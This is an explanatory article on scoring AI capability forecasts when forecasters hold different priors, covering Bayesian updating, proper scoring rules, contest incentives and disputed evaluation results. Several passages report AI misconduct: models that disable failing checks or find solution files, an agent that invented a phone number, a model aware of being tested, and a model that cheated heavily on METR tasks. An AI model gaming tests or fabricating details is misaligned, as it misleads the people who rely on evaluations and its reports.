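# Scoring forecasts of AI capabilities and evaluation results when forecasters do not share a prior

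## Forecasts, evidence and priors

People who follow artificial intelligence often make numerical forecasts about it, such as how many problems the best model will solve on a mathematics test by December, how likely a safety test is to find that a model can help with a cyberattack, or when an AI system will first complete some piece of real work without help. A score is a number that measures how good a forecast was. Sponsors can use scores to pay for careful and honest forecasts, and scores over many questions show whose forecasts deserve attention. However, AI forecasters start with very different expectations, and some scoring methods work only if everyone starts with the same ones.

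### One task, two forecasters

Suppose a developer hires an outside tester to judge whether its new model can build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Anna and Ben each forecast the tester's verdict. Each then tests the model privately and forecasts again before the tester gives the verdict.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a real test of this task on an AI agent (a system that works through a task in many steps, using software tools). The agent published its app, but it needed one avoidable manual intervention because it forgot where to find certain credentials. It also made up a phone number for Apple's review process.

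Anna runs an evaluation, which is a test of what an AI system can or will do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a numerical score. Many people instead use "benchmark" for a single evaluation and "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of governments.

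Resolving a forecasting question means deciding what its outcome was. Here the outside tester decides, and she needs a rule in advance. For example, the agent in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment needed human help once, so its run would count as a "no" under a strict rule but a "yes" under a lenient one.

A signal is a piece of evidence that one person observes. Anna's signal is the result of her own test, which in this example is either "yes" or "no". Her probabilities before she sees it are her prior, and her probabilities afterwards are her posterior.

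### Why a verdict is only a signal

A capable model can fail a test and an incapable one can pass, so running the test once cannot make Anna certain whether a model has the capability.

Failures of the first kind often have mundane causes. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent that could do the task may run into a CAPTCHA, hit a limit on how often it can call a service, or get stuck on an awkward button. The tester may also have written a prompt that suits a different model. Testers try to fix such problems through capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs at the level the evaluation is meant to measure, but they cannot be sure they have adjusted enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that because performance depends so heavily on the test examples and the prompt, it is difficult to prove with high confidence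 that a system cannot do something dangerous.

False passes come from shortcuts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists models that search for benchmark answers online, disable checks that their code fails, or find solution files left in the test environment. A model's training data may also have included the test questions or close paraphrases of them.

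Benchmark scores have the same weakness as verdicts. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a benchmark result as an observation that depends on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting or agent protocol, the computing budget, the judge and the date, plus an error term. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a comparison by the research group Epoch AI in which one model's score ranged from 74 to 80 percent depending on the configuration. On a benchmark of programming tasks, changing the scaffold (the software that controls an agent and supplies its tools) moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that any two scores on the same benchmark are hard to compare.

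So Anna needs to decide how far to trust a "yes" before she can learn anything from one.

### The update in full

Anna starts with a probability of 0.7 that the model has the capability. She thinks that her own test and the outside tester's will each return a "yes" with probability 0.8 if the model has the capability and 0.1 if it does not. These numbers come from Witkowski and Parkes's *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, which uses them for an imaginary buyer of a digital camera who forecasts whether another buyer will like it.

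Before she tests anything, Anna's forecast of a "yes" is an average over the two possibilities:

P(yes) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.56 + 0.03 = 0.59

Now her own test comes back "yes". Of the 0.59 that she had placed on this verdict, 0.56 belonged to the case in which the model has the capability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, therefore gives

P(capable | yes) = 0.56 / 0.59 = 0.949

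and her new forecast of the outside verdict is

0.949 × 0.8 + 0.051 × 0.1 = 0.76.

If her test had come back "no", the calculation would work the same way. She had given a "no" a probability of 0.41, of which 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 came from the case where the model is capable. Her belief in the capability would fall to 0.14 / 0.41 = 0.341, and her forecast of an outside "yes" would fall to 0.341 × 0.8 + 0.659 × 0.1 = 0.339. Both round to 0.34 only by coincidence, because they are probabilities of different things. After a "yes", they are 0.95 and 0.76.

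Ben is more sceptical about the model and more generous about tests. He gives the capability a probability of only 0.2, and he expects a "yes" with probability 0.9 from a capable model and 0.2 from an incapable one. His first forecast is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. By the same steps, his next forecast is 0.57 after a "yes" and 0.22 after a "no".

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the model has the capability, before testing | 0.70 | 0.20 |
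| Chance of a "yes" if it has | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a "yes" if it has not | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Forecast of an outside "yes", before testing | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| The same forecast after her or his own "yes" | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| The same forecast after her or his own "no" | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Belief in the capability after a "yes" | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Belief in the capability after a "no" | 0.34 | 0.03 |

Anna and Ben end up with different forecasts whatever verdicts their two tests return. More testing would not remove the difference if they kept their views of how tests behave. After a hundred "yes" verdicts, both would be practically certain that the capability was present, but Anna would forecast the next "yes" at 0.8 and Ben at 0.9.

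Yet they always move the same way. A "yes" raises both forecasts and a "no" lowers both. A little algebra shows why. Write q for the belief in the capability, a and b for the chances of a "yes" with and without it, and f for the forecast before testing. Then

rise after a "yes" = (a − b)² q(1 − q) / f

fall after a "no" = (a − b)² q(1 − q) / (1 − f)

For Anna the rise is 0.49 × 0.21 / 0.59 = 0.17 and the fall is 0.49 × 0.21 / 0.41 = 0.25. For Ben the rise is 0.23 and the fall is 0.12. Each forecast moves more after the verdict that the forecaster thought less likely. The rise and fall are never negative, and they are zero only if the forecaster was already certain about the capability (q is 0 or 1) or thinks the test is uninformative (a = b). Because a − b is squared, even a forecaster who believed that incapable models pass more often than capable ones would raise her forecast of a second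 "yes" after a first. Witkowski and Parkes use the same result for any number of possible states of the world, under similarly mild conditions.

The calculation assumes that if we already knew whether the model has the capability, Anna's verdict would not help us predict the outside tester's. If the outside tester reran Anna's set-up, flaws included, a "yes" from Anna would make a second "yes" nearly certain, but her belief in the capability would stay at 0.95. This is a concern for AI evaluations because shared tasks and protocols can produce shared errors, and 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit of the public record came from a single measurement programme.

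### Common and private priors

Anna's prior consists of all three of her starting numbers, because her forecasts depend as much on her views about testing as on her view of the model. The common prior assumption is that all participants start from the same probabilities and differ only in the signals they have seen. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), which proposes a way to pay people for reports that can't be verified, gives the usual reasoning that everyone has the same information before a task, and thus the same prior, and that each person then updates privately on what she alone observed.

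Imagine that Ben had started from Anna's three numbers. If her test then said "yes" and his said "no", they would forecast 0.76 and 0.34, a wide gap, but the gap would come entirely from the two tests. Let them tell each other their verdicts and both arrive at 0.66. With the priors they actually have, the same exchange leaves Anna at 0.66 and Ben at 0.29. They now hold identical evidence and still disagree. (Whether careful people can really end up like this, or must have overlooked some difference in their evidence, is a matter of dispute.)

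Anna and Ben have private priors, which are starting beliefs that may differ from person to person and that the scorer does not know. The scorer's ignorance causes most of the trouble. A scorer who knew that Anna started at 0.59 and Ben at 0.34 could infer a signal from each new forecast. Without the priors, the scorer can infer very little from a forecast of 0.34. It might be Anna's forecast after a "no" or Ben's before he has tested anything. Witkowski and Parkes add a third possibility: somebody who shares Anna's view of tests but initially gave the capability a probability of only about 0.06 would also forecast 0.34 after a "yes".

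### Whether a result will arrive

How much any of this matters to a scorer depends on what she will eventually have to compare the forecasts with.

Forecasts are easiest to score when the result will be published on a known date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people forecast, among other things, the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters did not share a prior. Those who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than those who expected it later, but both groups were scored against the same published result. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to repeat the exercise for 2026.

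In another situation, the result comes late or people dispute it. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that we may not live to see how long-range forecasts turn out. Disputes can arise within months. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses a forecast its writer made in January 2026, which gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI systems could organise a child's birthday party for some twenty guests, from the invitations to the cake. In August she asked two AI models to help grade it. One answered that this had probably happened already without anyone documenting it in public, the other that it probably had not, and she settled on "unclear". A harder forecast, that an AI system would write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, was difficult to grade for a different reason. AI agents had by then proved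 or refuted more than a dozen open questions, but several readers doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper. She called the forecast ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit".

Some forecasts can never be checked against an agreed result. The outside evaluator Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6 for signs of misalignment (roughly, a tendency to act against its developers' intentions) and found that the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Someone who had forecast that the model was aligned would therefore have had no result to check the forecast against. Similarly, if a government delays a model's release, nobody observes what an earlier release would have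 done. Lehmann adds that the outcome of a catastrophe may be clear, but nobody would be interested in a reward paid afterwards.

A question can also become impossible to resolve while it is still open. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. OpenAI then removed the category from its framework, so the question closed without an answer.

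When a result has been published, the scorer can compare each forecast directly with it using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which honest reporting earns the best expected score. The calculation uses neither the forecaster's prior nor anyone else's report. When the result is late, disputed or missing, the scorer may have to use other people's reports instead. Peer prediction, for example, scores one person's report by how well it predicts another's. What one report implies about the other depends on both forecasters' priors.

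## Scoring a forecast against a published result

Suppose Anna and Ben will forecast the best score that any AI model reaches on a benchmark by the end of the year. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the benchmark's maintainer will publish the result. She wants to score the forecasts, so she first has to decide what to ask them for.

### Ways to state a belief about a benchmark

Anna expects a middling result and is fairly unsure. Ben thinks models will stay about where they are, fail almost completely, or nearly solve the benchmark.

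| Best score at the end of the year | Anna's probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 20–40 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 40–60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 60–80 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 80–100 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The maintainer could ask for a single number, either the mean or the median. Practitioners who forecast quantities such as monthly demand or inflation usually do this, according to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), because writing down a probability for every point on a continuous scale is cumbersome. Here Anna and Ben would both answer 50 to either question, so their answers would not show that they disagree.

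She could instead ask for the probability that the score passes a threshold. The question is quick to answer and easy to resolve, but the answer covers only one point on the scale. At a threshold of 80, Anna says 0.05 and Ben says 0.25. At a threshold of 60, they say 0.35 and 0.30, and seem to nearly agree.

A set of quantiles covers more of the scale. The 10% quantile is the score that the forecaster gives the result a 10% chance of falling below. If Anna and Ben spread their probability evenly within each range, Anna's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 23, 50 and 77, and Ben's are 8, 50 and 92, which shows that Ben is less sure. But somebody who thought every score equally likely would answer 10, 50 and 90, almost the same as Ben, although Ben considers scores between 20 and 40 or between 60 and 80 unlikely. Three quantiles don't show the shape of a belief or how the last 10% is spread at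 either end.

The table gives a nearly full distribution, losing only the differences within a range, such as that between 61 and 79. But it takes effort to fill in. Many people don't have an opinion for every range, and they may enter numbers they have hardly thought about.

### Why honesty can be the best report

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected score, calculated from her own beliefs, by reporting those beliefs. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

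Some natural scoring rules are not proper. In the App Store example, after her own "yes", Anna believed there was a 0.76 probability that the outside tester would also say "yes". Suppose her score were the probability she had stated for the outcome that occurred. Her expected score would be 0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24 ≈ 0.64 if she reported 0.76, but 0.76 if she reported 1, so she would do better by claiming to be certain.

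The quadratic score removes this temptation. A forecaster who reports q receives 2q − q² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. If she believes that the event has probability p, she expects

p(2q − q²) + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p + 2pq − q²

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero when q = p. Reporting q while believing p therefore worsens her expected score by exactly (p − q)², so the score is strictly proper. If Anna reports 0.9 instead of 0.76, her expected score is worse by 0.14² ≈ 0.02. If she reports 1, it is worse by about 0.058.

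There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster who believes p expects a score of 1 − p(1 − p). Plotted against p, this is a strictly convex curve, which bends upwards on both sides of its lowest point at one half. The height at p of the tangent drawn at q is her expected score if she believes p but reports q. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at q, so a false report always lowers her expected score. As Witkowski and colleagues note, any strictly convex curve gives a strictly proper rule in this way.

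### Other scores, and a disagreement between them

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper. Reporting q while believing p costs

p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The expected loss from misreporting a belief differs between the logarithmic and quadratic scores mainly near 0 and 1. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster whose report is four percentage points away from her belief expects to lose 0.0016, whatever that belief is. Under the logarithmic score, she expects to lose 0.003 by saying 0.54 instead of 0.50, but 0.025 by saying 0.05 instead of 0.01. This is useful for questions about rare and dangerous findings, where the difference between 1% and 5% matters a lot. However, a forecaster who says 0 and is wrong scores minus infinity, so a sponsor who uses the rule to set payments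 risks charging her more than any forecaster could pay.

For a full distribution, statisticians often use the continuous ranked probability score. Write F(t) for the probability that the forecaster gives to a result of at most t, and x for the actual result. The score is

∫ (F(t) − 1[x ≤ t])² dt

where 1[x ≤ t] equals 1 if the result is at most t and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The expression inside the integral is the Brier loss on the question "will the result be at most t?", so the score adds up the Brier losses for every threshold on the scale. An honest probability minimises the expected loss at each threshold, so an honest distribution minimises the total. If a forecaster puts all her probability on one number, the formula reduces to the distance between that number and the result.

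The pinball loss is the appropriate score for a quantile forecast. Suppose a forecaster states u as her quantile at level τ (0.9 for the 90% quantile). Her loss is τ(x − u) if the result x is above u and (1 − τ)(u − x) if it is below. If she raises u by one point, her loss falls by τ when the result is higher and rises by 1 − τ when it is lower. These effects balance in expectation when she believes the result has probability τ of falling below u, so she minimizes her expected loss by stating her true quantile. For the median (τ = 0.5), the loss is half the distance between u and the result.

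Suppose the published result is 52. With five ranges, the integral becomes a sum over the four boundaries at 20, 40, 60 and 80. Anna's probabilities that the result would fall below each boundary were 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95, and the correct answers were 0, 0, 1 and 1. Her ranked probability score is 0.0025 + 0.1225 + 0.1225 + 0.0025 = 0.25.

| Score for a result of 52 | Anna | Ben | Who did better |
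|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score of the range 40–60 (higher is better) | −1.20 | −0.92 | Ben |
| Ranked probability score (lower is better) | 0.250 | 0.305 | Anna |
| Pinball loss, sum of three quantiles (lower is better) | 6.4 | 9.4 | Anna |
| Brier loss on "above 60?" (lower is better) | 0.123 | 0.090 | Ben |
| Brier loss on "above 80?" (lower is better) | 0.003 | 0.063 | Anna |

Ben leads on the logarithmic score because he gave the range 40–60 a probability of 0.40 and Anna gave it 0.30. How they distributed the rest does not affect this score. The logarithmic score is the only proper rule with this property, according to *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a paper describing a forecasting contest for AI agents. Anna leads on the ranked probability score because most of her remaining probability was close to the result, whereas Ben's was at the ends of the scale.

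A scoring rule for benchmark results should probably give some credit for near misses. The comparison by Epoch AI showed that a change of configuration can move a model's score by several points. If such a change had moved this result from 59 to 61, Ben's logarithmic score would have dropped from −0.92 to −3.00. A continuous ranked probability score would have changed by at most two points on a scale of 100, because it can never change by more than the result does.

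The choice of scoring rule, as well as luck, can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Witkowski and colleagues take an event whose true probability is 0.7 and two forecasters who report 0.9 and 0.51. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster at 0.51 does better in expectation, because 0.19² is less than 0.2². Under the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, the forecaster at 0.9 does better, with an expected score of 0.73 against 0.71. All strictly proper rules give the true probability the best expected score, but they can rank inaccurate forecasts differently. A sponsor should therefore announce the rule before seeing any forecasts.

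### What the proof needs

The proof for the quadratic score used only the forecaster's belief p, her report q and the outcome, so it holds however she arrived at p. Anna's 0.76 and Ben's 0.57 came from different priors, but reporting honestly is best for both. The maintainer doesn't need to know either prior, and neither forecaster needs to think about the other.

If we replace the forecaster's belief with the true probability θ in the same algebra, the expected quadratic score of a report q becomes 1 − θ(1 − θ) − (q − θ)². The middle term depends only on the question. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* that the forecaster with the highest expected total is therefore the one whose reports are closest to the true probabilities. This holds only if everyone answers the same questions. Even a perfect forecaster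 expects a Brier loss of 0.25 on a coin toss but only about 0.05 on an event with a probability of 0.95, so a forecaster who picks easy questions will seem more accurate than she is.

A low Brier loss can come from two different skills. Meteorologists split the average loss into three parts:

Brier loss = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Calibration error measures the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen more often from those that happen less often. Suppose that half of a set of models pass a test. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has no calibration error and no resolution, and her loss is 0.25. Another forecaster says 0.8 for half of the models and 0.2 for the rest, and the two groups pass at those rates. Her resolution is 0.3²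 = 0.09, and her loss is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

So the proof needs no shared prior, but it assumes that the forecaster wants only to maximise her expected score. This can fail if she dislikes risk, if she has a stake in the result or in how people use her forecast, or if she can influence the result.

### Risk, and an experiment on explaining the incentives

Suppose a sponsor pays one dollar for each unit of quadratic score. A forecaster who believes the probability of an event is 0.8, and reports that, receives 96 cents if the event happens and 36 cents if it does not. Reporting 0.5 guarantees her 75 cents. If she dislikes risk, she will report a number between 0.5 and 0.8. If she values money by its square root, a common way to model mild risk aversion, her best report is 0.74.

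Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, propose paying forecasters with a chance of winning a prize instead. The sponsor draws a random number and gives the forecaster a fixed prize if her loss is smaller than that number. With the Brier loss and a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, her chance of winning equals her quadratic score. A forecaster who wants the best chance of the prize should then report her true beliefs, whatever her attitude to risk.

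Real people may still not behave this way. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn at random. The experimenters told participants the probability that it had picked the red one, which was 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8, and then asked them to report that probability. Any other answer counted as false. All participants learned that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning the $8 prize. The groups, of about sixty people each, differed in what else they learned about the incentives.

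| What participants learned about the incentives | False reports, all probabilities | False reports, probabilities other than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the procedure in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

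Participants who saw all the numbers gave false reports about twice as often as those who saw none. Only 15% of them reported correctly in every round, compared with 50% of those who saw none. Another group started without numbers but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

Most of the false reports in the group with full information leaned towards 0.5, which improves the chance of winning in the less likely case and lowers the overall chance only slightly. If someone knows that the chance of red is 0.8 but reports 0.7, her chance of winning rises from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue and falls from 96% to 91% if it is red. Her overall chance falls from 84% to 83%. Several participants wrote afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because this guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. Risk aversion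 doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. The calculator helped somewhat, which suggests that part of the problem was the difficulty of combining the two chances.

Danz and colleagues also removed the forecasting task and asked people to choose directly among the pairs of chances. A large majority failed to pick the pair with the best overall chance. In an online version, explaining the ordinary quadratic rule also raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the centre, but it reanalyses the original data rather than running a second experiment.

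In the experiment, participants' answers moved about 29% of the way to the centre when the true probability was 0.2 or 0.8, and 15% of the way when it was 0.3 or 0.7. This bias is a particular worry for safety evaluations, where many of the interesting probabilities are close to 0 or 1. However, the participants were students who had to repeat a number they had just read, and experienced forecasters with real questions may behave differently.

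A sponsor could truthfully tell forecasters that honest reporting pays, and supply the formula on request. Only one of the sixty participants who were given no numbers asked for it. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding the details, but their verbal description worked almost as well as giving no description. A sponsor may not need to pay by score. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which elaborate payment schemes did not always produce better data than just asking people for their beliefs.

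### Forecasts by laboratory staff

Employees of an AI developer often know more than anyone else about how their next model will do on an evaluation. They also have money and reputations at stake, and some of them can affect the outcome.

A stake in the result does not by itself give a forecaster a reason to misreport. If an employee earns a bonus when the model passes a safety evaluation, she earns it whatever she forecast, so the bonus does not affect which report is best for her unless she dislikes risk. The forecaster who values money by its square root, for example, reports 0.74 when she believes the probability is 0.8. If she also gets a dollar when the model passes, her best report falls to 0.68, because a lower forecast pays her more if the model fails and she misses the bonus.

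An employee's stake in the forecast itself is more worrying. A high published probability of passing might please investors or speed up a release. Suppose this is worth k to her for each unit of stated probability. If she believes the probability is p and reports q, she maximises kq − (p − q)², so her best report is p + k/2. With k = 0.2, she overstates her belief by ten percentage points. A proper score still pulls her report towards her belief, but the sponsor would have to pay enough to outweigh the other reward, and may not know how large that reward is.

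A forecaster who can influence the result also has an incentive to make it more predictable. If she honestly reports a probability of p, she expects a quadratic score of 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 when p is one half and 1 when she is certain. An employee who has forecast a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities could use a weak prompt, allow too few attempts or choose a poor scaffold. Her forecast might match her belief exactly and earn an excellent score, while the evaluation understated what the model can do.

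The obvious remedy is for an outside tester to run the evaluation under a protocol fixed before anyone forecasts. Staff who can still affect the result could give unpaid forecasts, which the sponsor would publish separately. This would keep their knowledge available, but they would still have an interest in how the public reads their forecasts.

### Why a prize for first place distorts forecasts

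Many forecasting tournaments add up proper scores and give a prize to whoever has the highest total. Contestants then want to maximise their chance of coming first, and proper scoring does not ensure that honest forecasts are the best way to do so.

If Anna, at 0.76, and Ben, at 0.57, compete on the App Store question alone and both report honestly, Ben wins only if the verdict is "no", which he thinks has a probability of 0.43. If he reports 0.77 instead, he wins if the verdict is "yes", which he thinks has a probability of 0.57. Frongillo and colleagues give an example with three contestants and an event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice says 0.5, Bob says 0.9 and Charlie says 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win even though her forecast is exactly right.

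Numerical forecasts have the same weakness. If three people think every benchmark score from 0 to 100 is equally likely and all answer 50, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize. If one of them answers 49 instead, that person will win nearly half the time.

Contestants do exploit this. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest run by the data-science site Kaggle. He built one model of the games and another of what his rivals would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. The organisers got a forecast designed to win, and Landgraf spent part of his effort predicting other contestants instead of basketball.

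The simplest solution is to pay everyone by score, but a single large prize attracts more publicity and is easier to administer. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest must have one winner, no fixed rule for choosing that winner from the reports and results can make honesty strictly best. They therefore use a lottery. With n contestants, contestant i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others)

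where scores lie between 0 and 1. The others' scores appear in the formula, but she can't change them. Her chance of winning rises in step with her own proper score, so honesty is again her best choice. This remains true if she thinks that the others are better informed, and nobody has to share a prior. If Ben honestly reports 0.57, he gives himself a 51.8% chance against Anna. If he exaggerates to 0.77, his chance drops to 49.8%. (Anna, who sees things differently, also thinks that she has a 51.8% chance.) The method needs a score with fixed limits, which rules out the logarithmic score.

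However, one lottery is a poor way to find the best forecaster, since nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second design, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough independent questions, the most accurate forecaster is almost certain to win. But honesty is now guaranteed to be the best strategy only if contestants believe the questions are independent. That's hard to believe of AI benchmarks, because one strong new model can raise the top score on many of them at once.

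The second design also needs many questions. With 100 contestants, even a perfect forecaster wins each lottery only 2% of the time, while each of 99 very poor ones wins about 1% of the time, so with few questions one of the 99 could win the most lotteries by luck. Frongillo and colleagues give formulas for how many questions are enough. To be 95% sure that the winner's average squared error is within 0.1 of the best contestant's, about 1,500 questions would be enough if everyone were honest and the highest total score won. With a lottery for each question, the same guarantee requires about 444,000.

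Frongillo and colleagues suggest a compromise from machine learning. The organiser picks the winner at random, with odds that depend smoothly on total scores, so a small change in one report changes everyone's chances only slightly. Contestants may still gain by reporting a forecast slightly different from what they believe, but going beyond a set distance from their belief hurts their chances. The number of questions needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of contestants, as it does when everyone is honest. This analysis, too, assumes independent questions.

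### How many questions it takes

Even when every report is honest, a short record is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, give this as a reason for generating 1,499 questions to test AI forecasters. Each question resolves only to "yes" or "no", which makes it hard to tell a good 70% forecast from a slightly worse 60% one.

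Suppose that every event in a set has a true probability of 0.7. Carla always says 0.7 and Dan always says 0.6. When an event happens, Carla's Brier loss is 0.09 and Dan's is 0.16, so she gains 0.07 on him. When it doesn't happen, her loss is 0.49 and his is 0.36, so she falls back by 0.13. On average she gains

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

per question. After one question, Dan is ahead 30% of the time. After five, Carla leads with a probability of only 53%, and after ten with a probability of 65%.

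Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive the variance of such a difference. If two reports differ by d and the event has a true probability θ, the variance is 4θ(1 − θ)d². For Carla and Dan this is 4 × 0.21 × 0.01 = 0.0084, so the typical swing on a single question is about 0.09, nine times Carla's average gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting her advantage with a one-sided test at the 5% level, we need

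n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.0084 / 0.01² ≈ 520

independent questions. If Dan said 0.65 instead, we would need about 2,080, because halving the gap quadruples the number.

In a more general case, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compare an AI forecaster with a market price, assuming that the two typically differ by 0.15 and that the events are as likely as not to happen. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 in Brier loss takes about 350 questions, and an advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,400.

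These numbers hold only if the questions are independent. If the score differences on any two questions had a correlation of 0.1, 520 questions would be equivalent to 520 / (1 + 519 × 0.1), or about ten independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind would barely help, because the total could never be equivalent to more than ten. Benchmarks in the same year probably have this problem, because a forecaster who is too cautious about a new model on one benchmark will tend to be too cautious on that model's other benchmarks. To tell whether a forecaster is skilled or was lucky about one model, a sponsor needs results from several years and different kinds of question.

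## How forecasts of AI evaluations are resolved and how they have scored

Every scoring rule described so far needs a single published result to compare forecasts with. In 2026, several well-known AI evaluations produced more than one number that could be used as that result.

### One test, several results

In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents on long tasks, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day or so, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half of the time. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its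 testers couldn't measure it*. R&D World reports the estimate under this rule and under two others:

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

The choice matters this much because METR has few very long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more. When a model passes most of the tasks it attempts, the estimate of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% depends on a handful of long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

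Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, had forecast that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% quantile of 15 hours and an 80% quantile of about 40 hours. Under METR's usual rule, Sol does not affect how her forecast resolves, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview already had a horizon of at least 16 hours. That lower bound doesn't show whether Mythos Preview's horizon exceeds 24 hours. Under either of the other rules, Sol's horizon would be far above her 80% quantile.

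The software around a model can matter as much as the rule about cheating. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar games behave. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, or scaffold, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning with the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described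 a similar effect on Sol in July.

Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its earlier coverage. On the same harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92. A forecasting question about "the top score on the leaderboard" would be ambiguous, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses.

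Benchmarks also change after people make their forecasts. FrontierMath originally had three difficulty tiers. Epoch AI, which maintains it, added a harder fourth tier in summer 2025 and corrected the benchmark in June 2026. Someone who forecast "the FrontierMath score" in January 2026 might have meant any of several sets of problems.

Ambiguity also makes forecasts less informative before any result arrives. Suppose Ben gives a new model a 10% chance of passing 80% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and a 90% chance with the adapter. If he thinks either setup is equally likely to count, he maximizes his expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting 50%, but readers can't tell from that number that he is fairly sure about both results.

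### What a question has to fix in advance

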